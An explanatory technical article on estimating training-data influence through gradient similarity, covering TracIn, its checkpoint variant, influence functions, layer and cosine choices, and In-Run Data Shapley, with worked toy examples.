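# Tracing training-data influence through gradient similarity: TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley and related methods

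## How training on one example changes the loss on another

Training-data influence is the amount by which a single training example changed a trained model's result on another example. The terms "data attribution" and "data valuation" mean much the same thing. Developers can use influence to trace a strange prediction back to a mislabelled photograph, or to help decide which documents to include in the next training run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) separates methods that retrain the model on altered data from methods that use gradients. Among the gradient methods, static estimators use only the finished model, while dynamic estimators also use its earlier states from training. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley are dynamic estimators, and both rely on an approximation that a reader can check by hand.

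### The vocabulary of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a list w. The loss ℓ(w, z) is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example z. In the simplest case, z consists of an input x and the right answer y. The gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a short enough distance against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on z.

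Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats that move many times. At each step the training program draws one example, or more often a small group (a minibatch), averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Most programs save the parameters periodically, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Developers also hold some examples back from training as a validation set and measure the loss on them to check whether the model is learning anything that carries over to new data.

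The test example, written z′, is the example whose loss we want to explain. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced TracIn, that it need not come from a test set. It can even be the training example itself.

### One step, worked through

Suppose SGD has reached parameters wₜ and takes a step on a single training example z. The parameters move by

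wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = −η ∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

For a short move, the change in any smooth function is close to the dot product of its gradient with the move (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Applied to the loss on the test example, that gives

ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ℓ(wₜ, z′) + ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ).

Putting the SGD step in place of the move and rearranging,

ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

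The left side is the drop in test loss. The right side is the learning rate times the gradient similarity of the two examples, which is the dot product of their gradients at the same parameters. A step on z lowers the loss on z′ if their gradients point in broadly the same direction and raises it if they point in opposite directions. With a minibatch of b examples, the step uses the average of their gradients, so the right side becomes a sum of b terms, one for each example, equal to η/b times that example's gradient similarity with z′.

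A model with two parameters illustrates this. It predicts w·x, its loss is ½(w·x − y)², and it starts at w = (0,0) with a learning rate of 0.1. Training example A has x = (1,0) and y = 1. The test example has x = (1,1) and y = 2, so its initial loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient of the loss is (w·x − y) times x, which is (−1,0) for A and (−2,−2) for the test example. Their dot product is 2, so the predicted drop in test loss from one gradient step on A is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

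After the step, the parameters are (0.1, 0) and the prediction on the test example has risen from 0 to 0.1. The loss on that example is now ½ × 1.9² = 1.805, so the actual drop is 0.195.

The missing 0.005 comes from curvature. The approximation treats the test loss as a straight slope, with the steepness it has at (0,0), whereas the real slope flattens as the prediction gets closer to 2. The next term in the expansion is half the move times the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss) times the move again. Here all four entries of the Hessian are 1 and the move is (0.1, 0), so the term is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. A squared loss on a linear model has no further terms, which is why this accounts for the whole gap. The error grows with the square of the learning rate while the drop itself grows roughly in proportion to it, so small steps are what make the approximation good:

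| Learning rate | Predicted drop | True drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If A's label had been −1 instead of 1, its gradient would have been (1,0). The predicted rise in test loss would have been 0.2, and the actual rise 0.205.

The approximation may be less accurate in a real network, where the loss surface is far less regular. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual loss changes, step by step, for 100 test images on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. However, they had lowered the learning rate for this model, which makes the approximation more accurate, and a correlation shows only that the two quantities rise and fall together. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) made a stricter check by measuring the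 size of the error on the language model GPT-2. For a single step, the error was generally under 10% of the true change, and under 4% once they added the curvature term.

Before either paper, *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) used the same dot product to study how networks generalise, keeping only its sign or its cosine (the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients). In a network classifying pictures of clothing, a step on one picture at first reliably lowered the loss only on pictures of the same class. Later, a step on one class began to lower the loss on other classes too. Once a network started to overfit, improving on its training data while getting worse on the validation set, the effect faded towards zero even within a class. The similarity of two examples therefore depends on how far training has got.

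### Credit and removal

How much a training example mattered can mean how much of the loss reduction in a given run should be credited to it, or what the test loss would have been if the example had never been in the training set.

The total fall in test loss over training is the sum of the falls at each step. If each step uses a single example, the fall at that step can be credited to that example, and the credits add up exactly to the total. If a step uses a minibatch, it is less obvious how to assign the credit, but the one-step approximation offers a way to divide it among the examples by gradient similarity. TracIn adds up an example's gradient-similarity terms over the steps that used it.

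The removal question has its own quantity, the leave-one-out effect. Take the example out, retrain, and subtract the old test loss from the new one:

leave-one-out effect of z on z′ = ℓ(w without z, z′) − ℓ(w with z, z′).

The credit an example receives for lowering the test loss during a run can differ from the effect of deleting it and retraining, as duplicates show. If the training set contains only A and an exact copy of A, and SGD starts from (0,0) with both copies in every minibatch, the parameters settle at (1,0). There the model fits A perfectly, and the test loss has fallen from 2 to 0.5. The two identical examples share the credit for this drop of 1.5, so each gets 0.75. (Summing the one-step approximations over the whole run would give 1.526, an accumulated error of about 2%.) Deleting either copy and retraining gives the same final parameters and test loss, so each copy has a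 leave-one-out effect of zero. Deleting both leaves the parameters at (0,0) and the loss at 2.

This result is not limited to the toy example. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses a training set made of groups of interchangeable points, where the model needs only one point from a group to learn that group. If every group has at least two points, every point's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, however much the groups matter. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern for a small neural network trained on clustered points, where only the one point that is alone in its cluster gets a nonzero score.

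Garima and colleagues conclude from this that the removal question is inferior when the data contain near-copies. That seems too strong, because whether it is inferior depends on how the number will be used. The owners of two identical documents would have good reason to object if each were paid zero. But zero is the right value for a developer deciding whether to keep the second copy, because that copy adds nothing. Each zero assumes the other copy stays, so the two scores together don't justify deleting both. Bai and Zhi argue more broadly that an example's worth depends on what else is in the set, which a single fixed number per example cannot express.

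A drawback of credit is that it depends on the order in which examples are used. If training steps alternate between the two copies of A, the copy used first gets about 0.80 of the 1.5 and the other about 0.70, because early steps lower the loss more. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in larger runs, identical examples can get scores that differ by several orders of magnitude if the method counts only the steps that included each example.

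### Leave-one-out effects and influence functions

Much of the field has nevertheless treated removal as the standard. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed or reweighted an example. This definition is easy to explain to a layperson and applies to any kind of model, but the change is hard to measure. Measuring the effect of removing each of n examples takes n + 1 complete training runs, even if training is deterministic. In practice, test loss also varies with the random starting parameters and the order of examples, and this noise easily hides the effect of one missing example. Halving the noise by averaging takes four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to test just 50 training examples on a small version of GPT-2, with a training set of only 1,024 text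 sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one example removed.

Influence functions are a way to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. The idea is to give example z slightly more or less weight in the training loss and work out where the minimum of that loss moves. Removing z amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n. With ŵ for the trained parameters and H for the Hessian of the average training loss, the estimate is

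leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(ŵ, z′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ŵ, z).

This is again gradient similarity, computed at the final parameters with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. Removing z makes little difference where that constraint is strong, but can make a large difference where it is weak.

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that ŵ is the minimum, and that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularised logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, comes close to meeting these assumptions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual effects matched closely there. Neural networks do not come close, because developers usually stop training before the minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the loss has many minima.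 The Hessian may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. The two-copies model has this problem because its training loss does not depend on the second parameter. The usual fix is to add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian.

Researchers disagree about how much these violations matter. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed that the estimates match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes: retraining starts from scratch while the formula describes a small shift from the finished model, damping keeps the parameters near where they were, and the finished model had not converged. They argue that influence functions give a good approximation of the effect of removing an example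 while holding the model's predictions close to what they were. Most users thought they were estimating something else, but this quantity can still be enough to find a mislabelled example.

### Why follow the run

Influence functions also have a more basic limitation, unrelated to convexity. They use gradients from the end of training, when the model may have fitted an influential example so well that its gradient is almost zero. In the two-copies model, the gradient of A at (1,0) is exactly zero, so the damped formula gives A a score of zero. This score is correct for the effect of removing one copy, but it doesn't explain what lowered the test loss, because training on A and its copy caused the entire drop.

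Estimators that follow the training run use gradients computed while the example is still changing the parameters. They don't require a converged model or a convex loss, and their simplest forms don't require a Hessian. They apply just as well to a half-trained model, and they can show when during training an example mattered. However, they require saving the intermediate parameters or computing the scores during training. The formula must also match the optimizer, because the derivation above holds only for plain SGD.

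A simple sum of one-step effects also leaves out how a step on z affects later steps by changing the parameters at which their gradients are computed. Some dynamic estimators measure the effect of removal instead, for example by estimating what the final test loss would have been if one step had left out z and the rest of the run had continued as before.

Sign conventions differ between papers, and confusing them can reverse a ranking. From here on, a positive score means that the training example lowered the test loss, and a negative score means that it raised the loss. Garima and colleagues call these examples proponents and opponents, respectively. Koh and Liang's basic quantity has the opposite sign, because it is the rate at which test loss rises as an example gains weight. The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper also has a minus sign, because they define a step's utility as the change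 in loss, which is negative when the step helps.

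## Scoring examples from saved checkpoints with TracIn

TracIn extends the one-step approximation to a whole training run. Garima and colleagues started with an exact but impractical score and simplified it in stages, losing some accuracy each time, until it needed only saved checkpoints.

### The ideal score

Suppose SGD uses one training example per step. The ideal score of z on z′ is the total drop in test loss over the steps that used z:

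ideal score(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′)], summed over the steps t that used z.

As noted earlier, when each training step uses a single example, the scores of all training examples sum exactly to the test loss at the start of training minus the test loss at the end. This is the paper's one lemma. Garima and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the slopes of a function along a path add up to the difference between its values at the two ends.

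In the two-parameter model, the first step used A, moved the parameters to (0.1, 0) and lowered the test loss from 2 to 1.805. Suppose the second step uses a new training example B, with x = (0,1) and y = −1. The model predicts 0 for B, so B's gradient is (0,1) and the step moves the parameters to (0.1, −0.1). The prediction on the test example falls from 0.1 to 0, and its loss returns to 2. A's ideal score is therefore 0.195 and B's is −0.195. The two scores sum to zero, which is the change in test loss over the two steps.

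A is a proponent of this test example and B is an opponent. Garima and colleagues preferred these words to "helpful" and "harmful" because the test example may have the wrong label, in which case its proponents pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

The ideal score requires the test loss before and after every step, so developers would have to choose their test examples before training starts or save the parameters at every step. The score also doesn't extend to minibatches.

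### From loss drops to gradients

The one-step approximation solves the minibatch problem. Putting it in place of each drop gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the steps t that used z.

A's score is the 0.2 worked out earlier. When the second step begins, the test example's gradient is (−1.9, −1.9), and its dot product with B's gradient is −1.9, so B scores −0.19. The two scores now sum to 0.01 instead of 0, so the lemma holds only approximately.

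With b examples in each minibatch, TracIn divides each term by b and assigns each example the term that contains its own gradient. Splitting the drop in test loss equally would not distinguish the examples that helped from those that hurt, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in their survey. Suppose A and B form a single minibatch at (0,0), with an average gradient of (−0.5, 0.5). The step moves the parameters to (0.05, −0.05) and leaves the test loss at exactly 2 because the two examples' effects cancel. An equal split therefore gives both examples zero. TracIn describes their opposing effects better, giving A 0.1 and B −0.1.

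The correlation of 0.978 reported earlier supports this version of the score. It came from a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each comparison was for a whole minibatch, so the result supports the total credit that TracIn assigns at a step but does not test how that credit is divided among the examples.

### The checkpoint version

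TracIn still needs the parameters at every step that used z. TracInCP, the practical version, needs only k checkpoints w₁, …, wₖ:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k.

The derivation assumes that training uses each example exactly once and keeps the learning rate ηᵢ constant between consecutive checkpoints. The parameters at the step that used z are unknown, so the formula uses those from the next checkpoint instead. It also omits the factor 1/b, which does not affect rankings as long as the batch size b is constant.

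In practice the procedure is:

1. Save the parameters at intervals during training, and record the learning rate each time.
2. Choose which checkpoints to use, and whether to take gradients for all layers or only some.
3. Load one checkpoint and compute the gradient of the loss on the test example.
4. At the same checkpoint, compute the gradient of each training example separately, take its dot product with the test gradient, and multiply by the learning rate.
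5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at the other checkpoints, and add up the results for each training example.
6. Sort the training examples. The highest scores belong to the strongest proponents and the lowest to the strongest opponents.

Most of the computation is in step 4, which requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint. Random projection compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, making it practical to store the gradients and reuse them for new test examples.

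If the toy run saves only one checkpoint, after both steps, its parameters are (0.1, −0.1). The gradients at that checkpoint are (−0.9, 0) for A, (0, 0.9) for B and (−2, −2) for the test example, so A scores 0.18 and B scores −0.18.

| Score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.195 | −0.195 | 0 |
| TracIn | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |

The TracInCP scores are smaller because the model has already learned a little from A and B by the checkpoint, which makes their gradients shorter.

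TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, regardless of which examples were in the latest minibatches. Exact duplicates therefore get equal scores, which plain TracIn doesn't guarantee. The order of the examples within an interval also matters less. If B had come before A, the ideal scores would have been 0.205 for A and −0.205 for B, but the TracInCP scores would not have changed, because the parameters would have ended up at the same point.

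Garima and colleagues regard TracInCP as, in a sense, an improvement on the original TracIn score, since another run would use the examples in a different order. Wang and colleagues object that TracInCP can deviate significantly from the original score, and that its results depend heavily on which checkpoints the user picks. The first view suits someone deciding what to do with the data before the next run, who would rather average out chance details such as the order of examples. Someone dividing up credit for one particular model wants the history of that run, including those details, so the second view fits better.

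Users rarely meet the assumption of one visit per interval. When Garima and colleagues scored CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they saved a checkpoint every epoch but used only every 30th, so the model trained on each photograph 30 times per interval. They note that only the approximate version of the lemma needs the assumption. But without the lemma, a TracInCP score is not literally a share of the loss reduction, so it is safer to use the scores only to rank examples.

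Weighting checkpoints by their learning rates seems to matter less than one might expect. The learning rate fell a thousandfold over the CIFAR-10 run, yet weighting every checkpoint equally worked about as well for finding mislabelled photographs.

### Choosing checkpoints

If training keeps alternating between A and B, the parameters approach (1, −1), where the model fits both examples perfectly. Over the whole run, A's ideal score is about 1.97 and B's is about −1.97. TracInCP with a checkpoint after every pair of steps gives 1.8 and −1.8, which is fairly close. But the checkpoints contribute very unequally: the first adds 0.18 to A's score and the fiftieth adds 0.001. A user who kept only the fiftieth would conclude that neither example had much effect.

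Garima and colleagues saw the same thing on MNIST, where they could compute the step-by-step TracIn scores and use them as a reference. A single checkpoint from the middle of training correlated better with the reference than the final one did. Adding checkpoints raised the correlation, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling fast rather than being evenly spaced. They recommend taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it is falling faster. They also suggest skipping the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and anything after convergence, when the gradients are tiny.

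This evidence comes from one small network, but the toy run shows why the advice should hold more generally. On CIFAR-10, however, the 30th checkpoint was relatively good at exposing mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th exposed more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues suspect that the network learned different classes at different times. If so, choosing checkpoints only from a single period of fast loss reduction could miss what the model learned at other times.

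The original advice is also somewhat ambiguous about which loss should be falling. It refers to the loss during training in general, while Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey takes it to mean the loss on the test example. The second reading makes more sense for explaining one prediction, because the score divides up the reduction in that loss, but it requires choosing checkpoints separately for each test example. As a compromise, the system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints taken at large drops in validation loss.

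Many users don't choose among checkpoints and use only the last one. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, called this GradDot and compared it with TracInCP on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on four small datasets together and tested it with questions such as which number comes after 0, to be answered in digits. Two of the datasets had the same kind of question, one with answers in digits and the other with answers in words. The other two asked for the length of a word, again with one dataset for each answer format. To get a true ranking, they retrained the model without each dataset in turn and found that the two datasets with the same kind of question as the test mattered most. A second experiment used the same design with different tasks.

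With checkpoints saved every 128 steps of a 512-step run, TracInCP ranked both related datasets above both unrelated ones in each experiment. GradDot did the same in the first experiment, but in the second it ranked an unrelated dataset slightly above the one that matched the test questions in both task and format. Both methods ranked the related dataset with the wrong answer format above the one with the right format, the reverse of the order found by retraining.

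### Choosing layers

To save memory, Garima and colleagues computed their CIFAR-10 scores from the parameters of the last layer alone, and many others have done the same. The shortcut simplifies the score a great deal. For a fully connected last layer, ignoring its bias terms, the gradient similarity is a product of two numbers:

last-layer similarity = (h · h′) × (e · e′).

Here h and h′ are the activations that enter the layer for the two examples, and e and e′ are the gradients of their losses with respect to the layer's outputs. In an ordinary classifier, e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct label. Two examples therefore get a high score if the network represents them similarly just before the output and makes similar errors on them. The score leaves out the examples' effects on earlier layers, which can be a serious omission. Hammoudeh and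 Lowd report that some attacks that plant malicious training data are easy to see in a network's last layer while others are visible only in its first, even with the same architecture and dataset.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem, called the cancellation effect. Nearly every training example updates some of the parameters, such as the biases (constants added to a layer's outputs). If these updates go in opposite directions, the parameter hardly changes and contributes little to what the model learns. But each update still counts in full toward its own example's score. The scores therefore contain large positive and negative amounts that other examples canceled out, and these can obscure the differences that matter.

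Their measure of this, the cancellation ratio of a group of parameters, compares how hard the examples push with how far the parameters move:

cancellation ratio = Σ (learning rate × total length of all examples' gradients) ÷ Σ (distance moved by the next checkpoint), with both sums over checkpoints.

In a small network that sorts news articles by topic, biases made up 102 of the roughly 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings. Their gradients had a larger total length than the weights' gradients, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far as the weights.

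To find out whether cancellation makes the scores worse, Yeh and colleagues removed a test article's top proponents from the training set, retrained the network, and measured the change in the probability it gave to the correct topic. They did the same for opponents. A good score should make the probability fall in the first case and rise in the second. Leaving the biases out of the score nearly doubled the fall, from 0.036 to 0.065, and increased the rise from 0.011 to 0.046. They then compared layers, without biases:

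| Layers used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The last layer did badly. Removing the supposed opponents even made the network less confident of the right answer. The paper attributes this to later layers processing different articles in more similar ways. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of two articles was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

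They therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which uses only the word-embedding layer, where a language model stores a list of numbers for each word. A sentence has nonzero gradients only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words that two sentences share. It is cheap to compute, and it shows which words link the two examples. In one case, a harmless training comment was an opponent of a toxic test comment with a score of −9.2, and the word "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of it. (The formula in the paper begins with a minus sign, but its worked examples use the convention followed here.)

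The gradient for a word has passed back through all the higher layers, so the sum over shared words also reflects how each sentence uses them. In tests with made-up sentence pairs, the gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 when two examples used it for the same kind of negation, and −0.05 for an example with "not only". Sentences with no words in common still share the markers that language models add at the start and end of every input, and the gradients for those markers also carry some of the meaning.

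On BERT language models, TracIn-WE clearly beat the last-layer scores. Removing a test comment's proponents from a toxicity dataset lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.100 on average when they were selected with TracIn-WE, compared with 0.013 with last-layer TracIn. When the selection was limited to training comments that shared few words with the test comment, the falls were 0.018 and 0.006, so much of the advantage depends on shared vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to models that generate text, or to cases where only the last layer is trained. Their BERT experiments didn't include a score from all layers. Their news network experiments did, and there the first layer performed almost the same as all layers together. The evidence against using the last layer is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using the first.

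*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) found a very different result for GPT-2, which does generate text. For 4,096 pairs of examples, Schioppa correlated the gradient similarity from a single layer with the similarity from the full gradient. The word embeddings had the lowest correlation, at 0.16. The other six layers he tested ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, with the best in the middle. In BART, another language model, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. He recommends against selecting layers at all, since a random projection of the full gradient to 8,192 numbers reached 0.98.

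The two papers disagree less than their advice suggests, because they use different standards. Schioppa measures how well one layer reproduces the full gradient similarity. If Yeh and colleagues are right that cancellation adds a lot of noise to the full similarity, a single layer could give better scores that differ from it. Schioppa concedes that agreement with the full gradient may not be the definitive test, and he chose it partly because a test based on retraining would have required fine-tuning at least 50 models. Still, a correlation of 0.16 is hard to explain by noise alone. Scores meant to approximate changes in loss should include all the layers, because the derivation of TracIn includes every parameter that training changes.

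Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenge the cancellation argument. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, and retrained. The cancellation ratio did not reliably predict which layers gave useful scores, and the middle attention layers did better than layers at either end of the model. Combining layers by rank also worked better than averaging. They ranked the training examples separately for each layer and each validation example, then added the ranks, so that no layer dominated just because its gradients were large.

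That experiment removes nearly a third of the data at once to improve overall accuracy, while Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change one prediction. The best layer may well differ between the two tasks. Using all layers with a random projection avoids having to choose one. Someone who can use only one layer should test several on their own task, since there is little reason to default to the last one.

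### Dot product or cosine

The dot product of two gradients can be large because they point in similar directions or because one of them is very long. Long gradients usually come from examples the model gets wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that gradient lengths vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so the same misclassified or abnormal examples tend to appear at the top of the list for every test example.

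Garima and colleagues encountered this problem and removed misclassified training examples before inspecting their results. For a text about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain whom the model had correctly classified as an office holder, the top remaining opponents were texts labeled as being about artists. They described a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was one. A developer can learn something about the data from these examples, whereas a list of the model's worst errors would have been much the same for any text.

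Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, looked at the other side of the problem. If examples with high loss get scores that are too high, then examples that the model predicts confidently get scores that are too low, even if they are the reason it makes a certain prediction. They call this the low-loss penalty. Their remedy, renormalization, divides every gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, it gives a score they call GAS:

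GAS(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ × cosine similarity of ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) and ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints.

They tested it on a network that had to separate photographs of frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. Only 150 of the roughly 10,000 training images were zeros. Those 150 should have ranked highest when the test image was a zero, but the standard estimators consistently failed to rank them there. Renormalization improved every estimator, by up to 25 times on a measure of how well the ranking separates the zeros from the rest. In Isonuma and Titov's experiments, too, cosine similarity at the last checkpoint was the only gradient-similarity score that put all four datasets in the right order both times.

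Unlike the dot product, cosine similarity doesn't estimate a change in loss. Suppose the toy training set also contained an outlier C, with x = (1, −0.8) and y = 20. At (0,0) its gradient is (−20, 16). Its dot product with the test example's gradient is 8, against 2 for A, but its cosine similarity is only 0.11, against 0.71 for A. One step on C would lower the test loss by 0.72, against 0.195 for A, so the dot product correctly ranks C as having the greater effect. But C has that effect mainly because its own error is so big, and it would have a large dot product, positive or negative, with almost any test example. A is the better answer if the aim is to find training examples that are specifically relevant to this test example.

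Hammoudeh and Lowd add that gradient length has a significant effect on training and that renormalization doesn't imply otherwise. The lemma no longer holds after renormalization, so the scores can't be added up to explain a loss reduction. Renormalization also rules out a common use of TracIn, in which developers look for mislabelled data by ranking training examples by their score on themselves. Every example would get the same score, because the cosine similarity of any nonzero gradient with itself is 1.

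Dividing by the length of the test gradient is a smaller change than dividing by that of the training gradient. At any one checkpoint, the test gradient is the same for all training examples, so dividing by its length doesn't affect their order. The division only changes how much weight each checkpoint gets, giving more to those where the model already does well on the test example.

### Scoring an example that was never in training

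The TracInCP formula does not require z to have been in the training set. Garima and colleagues point out that the score can also estimate the effect z would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. This makes it possible to score candidate data before adding them.

A new example D has x = (1,1) and y = 1. At the checkpoint (0.1, −0.1), its gradient is (−1, −1) and its score on the test example is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. This is a good estimate, since one extra SGD step on D from this checkpoint would have reduced the test loss by 0.38.

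Adding up scores from several checkpoints is riskier, because D had no effect on any of them. Further training on A and B doesn't improve the model's prediction of D, so D's gradient stays at (−1, −1) and each checkpoint adds 0.4 to its score. After six checkpoints the score is 2.4, more than the entire test loss. If D had been in the training set, the model would have learned from it and D's gradient would have shrunk, as A's and B's did. The sum therefore combines separate one-step estimates and doesn't predict the effect of including D from the start. It also favors candidates over examples that the model has already learned. Comparing candidates with one another at the same checkpoints avoids that bias.

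## Scoring examples during the run with In-Run Data Shapley

TracIn splits the credit for a minibatch among its examples by gradient similarity. The split is natural, but Garima and colleagues did not derive it from a general theory of how to share credit. In-Run Data Shapley derives almost the same formula from such a theory, the Shapley value of cooperative game theory.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a utility function U, which gives the payoff U(S) that any group S of the players could earn by itself. The empty group earns nothing. A player's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, and it usually depends on who is already there. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to average. Imagine the n players joining one at a time in a random order, each receiving their marginal contribution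 to those who came before. The Shapley value of player i is the average of that amount over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [U(Pᵢ with i) − U(Pᵢ)], summed over all orders, where Pᵢ is the group of players ahead of i.

Suppose the two copies of A from earlier are the players, and a group's payoff is the drop in test loss after training on that group until the parameters converge. Either copy alone lowers the loss by 1.5, and adding the other lowers it no further. The copy that joins first is credited with 1.5 and the second with 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.75.

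With A and B as the players, A alone lowers the test loss by 1.5, B alone raises it by 2.5 (from 2 to 4.5), and the two together leave it unchanged. A lowers the loss by 1.5 if it joins first and by 2.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2, and the same calculation gives −2 for B.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
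- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of several utilities, a player's value is the sum of their values under each.
- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the payoff of the whole group.

Leave-one-out effects fail the last of these. They are zero for both copies of A, although the copies together earned 1.5.

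### Valuing data by retraining

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, made training examples the players and defined U(S) as the performance of a model trained on S alone. They required only the first three axioms, which determine the values up to a constant factor that efficiency then fixes. One of their motives was to pay people for their data, such as patients whose medical records train a diagnostic model. They also used the values to find mislabelled examples in three datasets, with a different type of model for each. Inspecting examples from lowest value to highest found the errors sooner than ranking them by leave-one-out effect, which did about as well as random order on two of the three models.

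The players can also be whole sources of data. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 British health centres that supplied records for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the overall population, but in the Nottingham records, patients diagnosed with colon cancer were not significantly older than those without a diagnosis.

Computing these values exactly is impractical for large models. A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs its own training run, so 20 examples already require more than a million. There is no general shortcut, because computing one player's value in an arbitrary game is #P-hard, as *Local Shapley* (2026) notes. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult logic puzzle. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimated the values by sampling. They drew a random order, added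 the examples one by one, retrained after each addition and recorded the improvement. Once performance came close to that of the full training set, they counted the remaining examples in that order as contributing zero. They repeated this with new orders and averaged the results. Stopping early avoids many training runs, but a single order can still take hundreds.

Random seeds cause a different problem, because the noise that hides leave-one-out effects can also swamp one example's marginal contribution to a large training set. *f-INE* (2025) cites earlier work that found the resulting rankings highly inconsistent. That work proposed replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight. This produces steadier rankings, but the values need not add up to the total. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 training runs to value only 1,000 photographs. The values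 separated mislabelled photographs from correct ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They attribute this to sampling error and the randomness of training.

More runs would reduce the noise, but the values would still describe an example's average contribution to models trained on many different subsets, not its contribution to any one model. Two models trained with different seeds therefore get the same values even if they behave differently. The axioms guarantee unique values only after someone has chosen the game, which includes deciding how to train on each subset. A learning rate tuned for a million examples may be a poor choice for a thousand, and retuning it for each subset would change the values. *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* argues more broadly that the values depend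 on a wide range of practitioners' decisions, many of which have nothing to do with the learning task.

### A separate game for each batch

Wang and colleagues chose a different game. The players are the examples in one minibatch, and a group's payoff is the drop in test loss that the step would have produced if it had used only that group's gradients:

Uₜ(S) = ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), z′), with the sum over the examples z in S.

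The update sums the gradients, and the learning rate ηₜ includes the usual division by the batch size b, so leaving one example out doesn't give the others more weight. Everything random about the step stays as it was in the real run, including which examples were in the batch and which units dropout randomly disabled. Each group therefore has one definite payoff, and no retraining is needed. Examples outside the batch are null players and get a score of zero.

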